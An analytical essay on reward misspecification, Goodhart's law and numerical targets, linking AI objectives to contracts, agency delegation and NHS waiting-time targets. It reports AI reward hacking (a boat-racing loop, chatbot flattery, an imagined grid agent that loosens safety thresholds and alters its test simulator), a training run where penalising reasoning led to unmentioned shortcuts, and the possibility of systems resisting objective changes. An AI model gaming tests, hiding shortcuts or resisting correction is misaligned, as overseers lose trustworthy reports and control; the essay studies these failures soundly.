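The officer's pay scheme left out care because the agency could not measure it. Other things are left out because nobody thinks of them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a badly specified reward with an incomplete contract. No one can write a complete contract, because it would have to state the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

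Reward functions have the same kind of gap. OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points without finishing the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also find similar causes for the gaps in contracts and in reward functions. Neither people drafting contracts nor designers can foresee every situation, and both leave things out to save money. Some contract terms are useless because no court could verify them, and some rewards are unusable because no one knows how to make an algorithm learn from them. Two firms that expect to know more next year may also deliberately leave a term open, to renegotiate later or let a court settle it. Parliament similarly left "reasonable preference" open in the Housing Act.

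Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, designers should look for the best objective they can write, knowing that it will be incomplete, instead of treating each failure as an isolated mistake. Sometimes that means rewarding a measurable result less than they could. For example, designers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they would find it hard to reward the car for letting other drivers merge. A strong reward for arriving quickly could outweigh whatever weak signal they have for courtesy.

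Economists also have a more drastic remedy: sell the business to the agent, who then gains or loses from everything that affects its profits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a social network could do something similar with its photo-tagging system by rewarding it for accurate tags and also for the network's size and advertising revenue, since offensive mistakes would harm both. Governments have less scope to do this, because a company's profit roughly reflects many things its customers care about, while a housing office has no comparable single measure. A pollution tax comes closest, because a firm pays for every ton it emits, but the tax covers only pollutants that the government measures, and the government has to choose the rate.

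### The multi-task model applied to AI

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. They assume that a task has several kinds of quality, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent responds to the evaluation and has finite resources. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into the unmeasured qualities than the principal would want, and usually puts in less. In their model, the agent pursues both the evaluation score and a partial version of the principal's real goal, like the officer who values care at a fraction *k*.

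Wang and Huang also define a distortion index for each quality, equal to the weight the agent acts on divided by the weight the principal would want. For the officer who values care half as much as speed, the index is 1 for speed and 0.5 for care. Among equally productive tasks, the agent is likely to neglect those with a low index. An index above 1 is a sign of too much effort, and they use this to explain why chatbots flatter. If the people who rate answers find it hard to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward gives too much weight to pleasing the user.

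A regulator can only guess how an engine maker will respond to a test, whereas a designer can often calculate how a reward model responds to each quality before the system goes into use. The calculation also needs the principal's true weights, which Wang and Huang would get from experts or user surveys. That may be feasible for a company's chatbot, but no one has settled the true weights for a public body. The index can therefore show how far a system departs from a given set of weights, but not which set is right.

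Their second theorem concerns software with access to many tools, such as a search engine or a payments system. Each tool and each interacting pair of tools needs checking. If every pair interacts, ten tools require at least 55 checks, twenty require 210 and forty require 820. An evaluation team that manages five checks per tool would cover about 91 per cent of them with ten tools, 48 per cent with twenty and 24 per cent with forty.

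Wang and Huang's conclusion that distortion grows without limit does not follow. In their model, as in the fixed-wage result, an agent that nobody evaluates divides its effort correctly, because its only remaining motive is a weaker copy of the principal's. Distortion comes from rewarding some qualities and not others, so very low coverage may do less harm than moderate coverage if the agent has good values to fall back on. If it does not, low coverage is as dangerous as they fear. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable agents will start to spend effort on making their work harder to evaluate.

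### The intelligible principle as an objective function

Congress is also a principal when it delegates power to an agency. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that the "intelligible principle" requirement means the agency's actions must serve a goal, which in mathematical terms is "a type of objective function". They reason that since courts accept even the public interest as a goal, they must also accept a precise and measurable one. If Congress authorised an agency to make rules with machine learning, Congress would have to think about the objective and would probably give more guidance than usual.

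An objective function chosen by Congress would easily count as an intelligible principle, but most intelligible principles are not objective functions. The Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows the difference. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect money from telecommunications carriers to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The statute set no rate or cap and said only that the contributions should be "sufficient". Consumers' Research, a campaign group, argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit.

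The Supreme Court disagreed by six to three. It read "sufficient" to mean that the FCC could collect neither less nor more than the programme needed. Congress had also specified who could benefit and required that a subsidised service be essential, affordable and already widely used. The Court added that a numerical limit can leave an agency with practically boundless power, and that words can constrain it tightly. Congress's conditions are constraints that rule out some programmes but, unlike an objective function, do not rank the programmes that qualify.

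The FCC's own formula divides the fund's projected expenses for the quarter by the carriers' projected revenue, and each carrier pays that share of its own revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the share was 25.2 per cent, so a carrier expecting revenue of $1 million owed $252,000.

Coglianese (2021) suggests in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that automation could create more demand for clear statutes than any judicial revival of limits on delegation would, because machine learning needs a goal stated in precise mathematical terms. Someone has to supply those terms, but it need not be Congress. The FCC wrote its formula under a statute that said "sufficient", and an agency with a learning algorithm could do the same under a statute that said "public interest". Coglianese and Lehr's own argument implies that the vaguer wording is already lawful, which removes some of the pressure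 on Congress to write clearer statutes.

Judges have applied little pressure either. A 2025 comment in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax" and says the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. That was still true in July 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justices Roberts and Gorsuch Cast Doubt on the FTC's UDAP Rulemaking Authority* (2026), although Justice Gorsuch continues to argue for a stricter rule. The major questions doctrine requires "clear congressional authorization" for some executive actions. The Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, but the justices could not agree on what that doctrine means or even whether it exists, as the law firm Hunton's *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine* explains. Even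 a clear grant of power would not specify how an agency should weigh one value against another.

### A limit is different from something to maximise

Unlike most targets, an objective function has no level at which the system can stop. Suppose the agency replaces the officer's bonus with a speed target that takes five hours to meet. If she cares about the work, she spends the other five hours on care and produces the full 8.94. If the agency sets the target too high, so that it takes eight hours to meet, she still has two hours for care and produces 8.49. An optimiser told to maximise speed would spend all ten hours on speed and produce 6.32.

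But if she cares only about going home, she meets the five-hour target and leaves, and the value is 2√5, or 4.47, which is worse than the optimiser's result. A target leaves some of the agent's effort free, and the results depend on how the agent uses it. The truck engine makers used that freedom to save fuel on the highway.

Designers can write a target into software as a constraint, but they still have to decide what the software should maximise once it has met the constraint.

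### Norms, courts and second thoughts

People bring their own standards to a job. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It trained in an empty room, and when a vase later appears in its path, it knocks the vase over. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, although her contract does not mention it. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts and social customs have added a term to her contract that she can work out for herself.

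To do this, software would have to predict which actions a community would condemn and then penalise them in its calculations. Language models have made progress with prediction because their training text contains much about norms, but they also make mistakes. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that might suggest a bar for the evening in a place where drinking is prohibited. Whether a language model penalises the actions it expects people to condemn depends on its training, and a conventional optimiser does so only if its designers put such a penalty in the formula. A ban on breaking things would not be enough, because the boxes might contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case no one would mind about the vase.

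Employers can also correct a bad measure with their own judgement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a repair shop that paid mechanics for completed repairs, which led the mechanics to mislead customers about what needed fixing. A manager who notices this can reduce a mechanic's bonus even though no formula measures honesty. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, find that better objective measures can sometimes make it sensible to rely more on judgement, because they make the working relationship more valuable and so give the employer less reason to withhold a discretionary bonus that a worker has earned. A fixed objective does not allow this kind of correction while the system is running.

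Courts can also fill gaps in rules when software is involved, but only after the software has acted. A firm that expects a judge to read a rule in light of its purpose has a reason to be careful beforehand. The likely judgment affects an optimiser's behaviour only if its designers include it as a penalty or a constraint.

An objective may be easier to change when the agent is software. To change a contract, the principal normally has to pay the agent to agree, and they bargain from the terms of the old contract. Engine makers could hold EPA to the wording of its rules and go to court over a deadline. A designer can rewrite an objective without asking the optimiser. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warned in 2018 that a powerful system might resist the change or hide information to prevent it, but called the idea speculative. That possibility is less remote now that some models recognise when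 they are being tested, because designers who cannot rely on a test may not learn that the objective needs changing.

The simple model also has only one principal, whereas an official takes orders from ministers, legislators and courts. When their orders conflict, she can ask for clarification or put off the decision. Software also has several principals. Stanczak and colleagues say that a language model's principal could be its user, its designer or a company. In a benefits office, these might be a caseworker, an agency and a supplier. An optimiser that serves all of them needs a rule, set in advance, for resolving their disagreements.

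### Where software is safer than people, and where it is worse

Software's main advantage is that it has no interests of its own. Coglianese and Lehr point out that American courts distrust delegation to private firms because firms pursue their own interests, whereas an algorithm optimises the objectives its users specify. Coglianese adds that it should be less prone to shirking and corruption than an agency with thousands of officials. This advantage holds only if the people who specify the objective answer to the public.

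Software can also be more consistent than people. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of the fifteen busiest judges in one US disability benefits office, who individually granted anywhere from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent of claims. Designers can test software on thousands of invented cases before it decides a real one. Officials can overrule it or switch it off, although Coglianese and Lehr concede that when a system is very fast, officials may be able to intervene only after it has acted.

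An optimiser's lack of private motives is also a weakness. An officer with even a moderate concern for care protects most of the value that her pay scheme leaves out, whereas an optimiser without that concern protects none of it. Greater ability can make this worse. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in 2022 that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. An error in a shared formula also affects everyone's cases, whereas one official's misreading affects only her own.

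A government cannot fine software. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model in which an AI agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score. The firm that owns the agent cannot control this split and chooses only how much capacity to give it. A public agency that can rewrite its system's objective is in a stronger position than that firm, provided it notices the problem.

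Another response is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong rewards only in the first. A benefits agency could let software check records and calculate payments while officials listen to claimants, a task Coglianese thinks people will still do well. This works only if the tasks can be separated. A claimant may mention something in conversation that changes how much she should receive, so the official who hears it must have the power to change the payment.

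## How optimisation separates a measure from the value behind it

The benefits officer who neglects care and the engine maker who designs for the laboratory both gain by weakening the link between a measure and the value behind it. But a measure can also lose that link when everyone is honest and diligent, because a hard search for high scores finds cases where the score is wrongly high.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

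In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises with a certain measure of the money supply, but the pattern may disappear when the bank tries to steer spending by controlling that measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this wording alongside a similar law from the social scientist Donald Campbell, who arguably came first. Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

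The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers usually credit it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in a 1997 article on audit in British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin in 1996. The slogan overstates the problem. A measure can stay useful long after it becomes a target, and how long depends on why it diverges from the value behind it.

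### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. In the simplest, called regressional, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score.

Suppose a government tries out many job-training programmes and expands those with the best measured results. Call a programme's true value *V* and the error in its evaluation *e*, so that the measure is *M* = *V* + *e*. Let *V* and *e* be independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of zero and equal variance. A programme that scores 4 then has an expected value of 2. The value and the error have the same distribution, so neither deserves more of the credit for the score, and because they add up to 4, each must average 2. In general,

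E[*V* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*e*))

so if the error had three times the variance of the value, the expected value would be 1.

The government will be disappointed, but it has still chosen well, because a programme that scores 6 has a higher expected value than one that scores 4. The highest score may not be the best choice if some evaluations are noisier than others. If a programme scores 4 in a small pilot whose error has three times the variance of the value, its expected value is 1. If another scores 3 in a larger trial where the two variances are equal, its expected value is 1.5, so the government should prefer it.

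Extremal failures occur when the search for high scores leads to conditions unlike those in which people first observed the link between a measure and the value behind it. A benefits agency might find that offices taking 20 minutes over a claim make no more mistakes than offices taking 30, and set a target of five minutes, even though no office in its data worked that fast. Sometimes the relationship changes at a threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read low once the wind exceeds their design limits. A government that allocated storm aid by those readings would underestimate the damage in the places with the strongest winds.

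In causal failures, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the value. A government may choose sites for wind farms by measured wind speed, but if it builds enough turbines in one area, they slow the wind there. A regulator may also change the measure directly. For example, a council told to reduce the number of overcrowded households on its list could strike some of them off, which would improve the figure without making any home less crowded. Exams are a less obvious case. Pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on another, partly because general test-taking skill helps with both. If teachers drill that skill, scores on both tests may rise while each predicts the other less well.

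Adversarial failures require someone whose aims differ from those of the body using the measure. Suppose a transport ministry funds the road schemes with the highest forecast benefits, and a construction firm wants the most expensive schemes to go ahead. The firm can commission optimistic forecasts for those schemes, so that when the ministry selects for high forecasts, it also selects for expensive roads. Rewards can have a similar effect. In an often-told story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to claim the money. The truck engines that polluted on the highway are another adversarial failure, because their makers knew what EPA would test.

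The mechanisms need different responses. A larger trial reduces the error in an honest evaluation, but it does not help when a firm pays for its own forecasts.

### When further selection becomes useless or harmful

In the regressional example, a higher score always meant a higher expected value. That depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. If such errors are more common, a government that accepts only the highest scores can do worse than one that chooses less strictly.

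Suppose there are 10,000 programmes to choose from. Their true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluations are perfect, except that a misplaced decimal point adds 100 to the score of one programme in every 1,000.

| Programmes chosen, from the top | Number with a misplaced decimal | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 |
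| 20 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Stricter selection helps at first, but by the last row the government does no better than by picking at random, even though 999 of every 1,000 scores are exactly right.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove similar results for several distributions. They also model the measure as the true value plus an independent error, and examine what happens as selection narrows to an ever smaller top share. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare (the tail of the error distribution).

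| True value | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Expected value keeps rising |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Expected value rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | Expected value rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure becomes an excellent guide |
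| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The measure eventually points the wrong way |

A power law is a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, as with personal wealth. If a power-law error is at least 10, it exceeds 10 by some fixed percentage on average, and an error of at least 100 exceeds 100 by the same percentage. A bad programme needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same high score, so when it does reach that score, it overshoots by more on average. Among the top scorers, the worse programmes therefore tend to have the highest scores.

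El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it is harmful. In the third row of the table, the harm is limited to losing what moderate selection would have gained, because even the most extreme selection leaves the government no worse off than choosing at random. In their worst case, the error depends on the value. The errors still average zero and have the same variance at every level of value, but extreme errors are more common among the worst options. Expected value then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

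Knowing how well a measure correlates with a value is therefore not enough. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counterproductive, where *ρ* is the correlation across all the options. With a correlation of 0.99, the smallest safe share is about 14 per cent. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Their formula for normally distributed errors implies that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 still ranks the selected options well until the share selected falls to roughly one in 50 billion.

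El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations change what a user wants. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the version with the highest measured score had a true score of 986. The simulation is deliberately simple, and they do not offer it as compelling evidence about real systems.

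Majka and El-Mhamdi study what happens when the error depends on the value. If both are normally distributed and the value varies more than the error, the measure loses almost all its power to rank the top cases, but the expected value keeps rising, an outcome they call benign. In a second example, large errors go with low values, and selection drives the expected value down to its minimum. It falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, so thin-tailed errors can be harmful too. Regulators may well meet this second pattern, because the firm with the dirtiest engine can have the most to gain from a misleading test.

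*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies the tail results to general-purpose AI. Maier and colleagues argue that no objective fully captures what developers want, and that training never achieves the stated objective exactly, because data, models and computing power are finite. The resulting error can grow in any direction the objective does not constrain, so they consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default. Developers cannot tell in advance when optimisation will become harmful, because that would require a mathematical statement of the true goal. Maier and colleagues conclude that there should be a principled limit on how far developers optimise.

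Their case for caution is stronger than their case for the default. Not knowing how thick the tail of an error is does not show that it is thick, and the theorems cover only particular distributions. A government can also learn something about the errors by following up a random sample of its training programmes and comparing the results with the scores. But a sample reveals least about rare, huge errors. If the government checked 100 of the 10,000 programmes in the earlier example, it would have only about a one in ten chance of finding a misplaced decimal.

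### Objectives that leave out something people value

So far we have treated the error as a number added to the value. Like the incomplete contracts that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, an objective can also fail because it omits some of the things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out what happens when an optimiser pursues such an objective indefinitely.

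In the model, people value several attributes of the world and the objective mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources. The first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could take resources from it and use them to increase a measured attribute, which would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

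Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the size of the loss with two attributes, *x* and *y*, whose sum is the total value. Resources limit them to combinations in which 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20, and neither can fall below zero. The best combination is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that maximises *x* alone drives *y* to zero and raises *x* to 4.25, which is then the total value. A society that started with 3 of each would lose value, while one that started with 2 of each would gain slightly.

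If *y* can fall as low as −10, the optimiser will take it there, even though this raises *x* only from 4.25 to 4.32 and the total drops to −5.68. Because the objective leaves out *y*, even a tiny gain in *x* outweighs any loss in *y*.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem generalises this. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Under that assumption, optimisation will eventually take total value below any given level, however low, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers included. In their illustration, a content-recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Optimising any two of the four eventually reduced total value.

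The theorem assumes that the objective never changes, that the optimiser never stops, and that every attribute competes for resources. If improving a measured attribute took nothing away from an omitted one, the optimiser would gain nothing by reducing the omitted one.

Neth also objects that the theorem does not establish a loss from optimisation when the omitted attribute cannot fall very far, as in the society that started with 2 of each. He further objects that its main condition excludes any scale of value with a worst possible score, although a proxy can fail on such a scale too. He proposes a different condition, "Actual Balance", which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Complete optimisation then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This condition is easier to apply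 to a public body, because its managers can ask whether any improvement in the measured results would make up for the worst possible level of something the measure leaves out.

### Why a more capable optimiser needs a better objective

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained machine-learning systems against a reward model, a simplified, learned stand-in for human preferences, and found that true value rose and then fell. Most early examples of such failures did little harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when they would become catastrophic.

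They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A highly capable robot that pursues a random goal will rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result is likely to be much worse. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold somewhere between the two. Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that an objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

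information ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *D* is roughly the information needed to identify an acceptable outcome, so it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome is averaged over the environments it might face, and *p* is that average for the most attainable outcome. If *p* is one in a million, the objective has to cover about a million alternatives, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

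The sizes of *D* and *p* matter greatly. If the best outcome scores 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the score associated with a random goal is 0.001, then *D* is about 4 bits. With *p* at one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an agent that writes and runs a company's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are their judgement about complex environments and do not come from the theorem.

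The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but people who know that one blackout is bad can infer that most others are too. A second version groups outcomes into classes and assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals the value of every other outcome in its class, but nothing about other classes. The requirement then depends on how attainable a whole class is. If designers could describe a broad class of acceptable outcomes that is almost always attainable, such as a year without a major blackout, *p* would be close to 1 and the multiplication would disappear. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this will work for most objectives, because similar outcomes may all be unattainable for the same reason.

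One imagined example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. An incompetent agent could not do either. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but they would also have to anticipate all the others.

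A third result, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. If the agent is penalised for departing from a safe starting policy, so that it optimises only weakly, some objective and some strength of optimisation will do better than the uninformed starting point, however little information the designers can provide. This requires only that some of the equally promising starting policies are in fact better than others. But the result does not identify which objective or strength to choose, and the improvement may be small.

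All three results concern objectives that depend only on outcomes and that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. They do not cover rules about which actions are acceptable, or objectives that people keep revising.

### A penalty that changed what a model wrote

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

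Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 per cent refers to how often words associated with hacking appeared. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that indicate hacking became 26 per cent more common. If the number of shortcuts grew by that much, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

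This is a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. The words were evidence of shortcuts, and the penalty acted on the words rather than the shortcuts themselves. The model need not have intended to hide anything, because training favoured whatever reasoning escaped the penalty. Similarly, an agency that disciplined its inspectors for every fault they reported would get fewer reports, but the factories would be no safer. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

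### Whether the proxy or the optimisation is at fault

In a 2024 article, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argued that simplified metrics themselves distort the values people care about. He used the term "value capture" for cases where such metrics replace complex values. For example, a researcher who wanted to do good work may end up wanting citations instead.

Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but attributes most of the damage to optimisation. Every usable measure leaves something out, and people often need a measure to make a decision. Someone who glances at her step count for a rough idea of her fitness loses little, but she has a problem if she gives up sleep to raise the count.

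He also offers a way to judge whether a better objective is worth what it takes to find and pursue it. The loss from a proxy is the best attainable value minus the value that results from maximising the proxy. In the two-attribute example, this loss is about 2.4, so it would be worth giving up to that much value to replace the proxy with the true objective. A society that had 3 of each attribute could avoid 1.75 of the loss by changing nothing.

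Neth argues that procedures such as cost-benefit analysis are often self-defeating in the long run, because no one can write down a complete account of what matters and an incomplete one fails when someone maximises it. His results give no estimate of how long this takes, so a government that uses a rough measure for three years may replace it before it does harm.

His model also holds true value fixed, so it cannot represent value capture, the harm that worries Nguyen, in which people's own values change. Public bodies have reason to worry about this too, because managers who still care about patients' health can notice when their waiting-time figures have become misleading, but those who have come to see the figures as the purpose of the job have no reason to check. Value capture may therefore explain why an institution keeps using a proxy after optimisation has made it misleading.

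### Which results apply to human institutions

The regressional result also applies to people, because it depends on selection and error. A minister who picks the best-scoring programme should expect it to fall short of its score, just as if a computer had picked it. The exact halving requires normal distributions with equal variances, but an option chosen by a noisy score usually falls short to some degree.

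The tail results also apply, but how much they matter in practice depends on how many options someone searches. An official who picks the highest-scoring of ten programmes from the earlier example has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering one with a misplaced decimal. Software that searches all 10,000 is certain to choose such a programme. An agency could therefore rely on the same measure for years without trouble, then run into this problem when it hands the choice to software.

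Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies only partly to people. Its extreme conclusion requires an agent that gives omitted attributes no weight and never stops optimising. Most officials share at least some of the benefits officer's concern for unmeasured work, and they also get tired, stop work at the end of the day and answer to courts. A firm under strong pressure to profit comes closer to the model, though it too faces other laws and the risk of scandal.

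The catastrophe theorem applies least directly, because it assumes an agent that understands its environment completely and can carry out the best plan for its objective, which no hospital or ministry can do. Goldilocks' Law may still help explain why crude targets sometimes work for people, whose limited abilities keep them close to ordinary practice. If so, a target's good record with human staff is weak evidence that a far more capable optimiser could safely pursue the same measure.

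These theorems are too optimistic about institutions in that they do not model people who study a measure in order to beat it. Majka and El-Mhamdi list such adversaries as a subject for future work. An error that is too rare to matter among honest applicants can become common once applicants learn that it benefits them.

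## What numerical targets did in hospitals and schools

In 2000, a patient in England could wait 18 months for a routine operation after a specialist had recommended it. A hospital told to shorten such waits can treat more people. It can also take staff and beds from work that nobody measures, choose patients who are easier to treat, or falsify its records. All four improve the reported waiting time, and a hospital may use several at once. Studies of English hospitals and Chicago schools have found signs of each, and evidence that one crude target saved lives.

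### Targets with penalties attached

From 2001, the government gave every organisation in the English National Health Service (NHS) a rating of zero to three stars, based on about 50 measures. A few key targets mattered most, including the maximum wait for a routine operation, which had to fall in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to six months in December 2005. By 2008 the limit was 18 weeks, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Under this system, which became known as "targets and terror", managers could lose their jobs over poor results and gained more freedom from central control if results were good.

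The penalties seem to have mattered more than the targets. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. Bevan and Hood (2006) recount in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that the target became a key one in the star ratings in 2002–03, and that by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent. In emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004.

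Those figures came largely from the organisations the government was rating, and they have no comparison group. Something else may have improved at the same time.

### England and Scotland

A better test became possible in 1999, when devolution gave Scotland control of its own health service. Scotland kept a guarantee on waiting times but, unlike England, did not publish each hospital's results or punish managers who missed it. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared patients' waits in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004, leaving out the year of devolution. They subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English waits, which removes the effect of anything that altered waits equally in both countries.

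| Position among patients, from shortest wait to longest | Estimated effect of the English policy |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 day longer |
| 25th percentile | 1 day longer |
| Median | 1 day longer (could be chance) |
| 75th percentile | 11 days shorter |
| 90th percentile | 55 days shorter |
| Average of all patients | 13 days shorter |

The largest reductions were among the long waits that the policy targeted. Much of the difference arose because waits grew longer in Scotland, so the result depends on the assumption that English waits would also have grown without the targets. Waiting times also worsened in Wales and Northern Ireland, which makes the assumption more plausible. England was also raising health spending, but the main estimates held up when Propper and colleagues adjusted for spending and staffing.

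At least part of the improvement was real, because English hospitals treated more people. Their admissions for non-emergency care rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland. Propper and colleagues checked whether hospitals had taken the effort from other care, and found no effect on the number of emergency admissions or on how long patients stayed. English hospitals under more pressure from the target also did not admit fewer of their urgent cases quickly, which they might have done if they were putting people who had waited a long time ahead of sicker patients.

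England's death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland's, and by 2.1 points among emergency heart attack patients. A limit on waits for routine operations is unlikely to have helped heart attack patients survive, so these figures are better read as showing that the target did no visible harm than that it helped. Within England, death rates were no higher at the hospitals under the most pressure.

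National death rates can miss serious local harm, however. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary committee's finding that at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. This is the clearest case of effort shifted away from unmeasured work, and a study of mortality could not have detected it.

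### Patients who left the list

An English hospital could improve its waiting figures without treating anyone. It could suspend patients who were medically unready or could not attend, which stopped the count of their waiting time, or it could remove patients from the list altogether. Both steps were often legitimate, since some patients recover, die or go elsewhere for treatment.

To see whether the target affected these decisions, Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would breach the limit unless it treated them within three months. When this share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1 per cent, suspensions by about 2 per cent and removals by more than 2.5 per cent. In each quarter, a hospital at the 90th percentile of pressure would admit about 400 more patients than one at the 10th, but it would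 also remove about 180 more from its list and suspend about 70 more.

Suspensions cannot explain the 13-day reduction, because the study counted each wait from the decision to admit a patient until the day of admission, including any time under suspension. Removals are a bigger problem, because patients who never reached hospital do not appear in the admission records, and the study's measures of quality cover only people who received treatment. Propper and colleagues conclude that the removals probably either reflected better management of the lists or were too few to affect patients' health overall. They also acknowledge that some removed patients may have received no hospital treatment, and their data cannot show what happened to those people.

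Auditors found some outright falsification. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine NHS organisations had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the staff responsible were following procedures they did not know were wrong, while others appear to have manipulated the figures deliberately. In spot checks at 41 organisations in 2002, the Audit Commission found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the true rate of misreporting is unknown.

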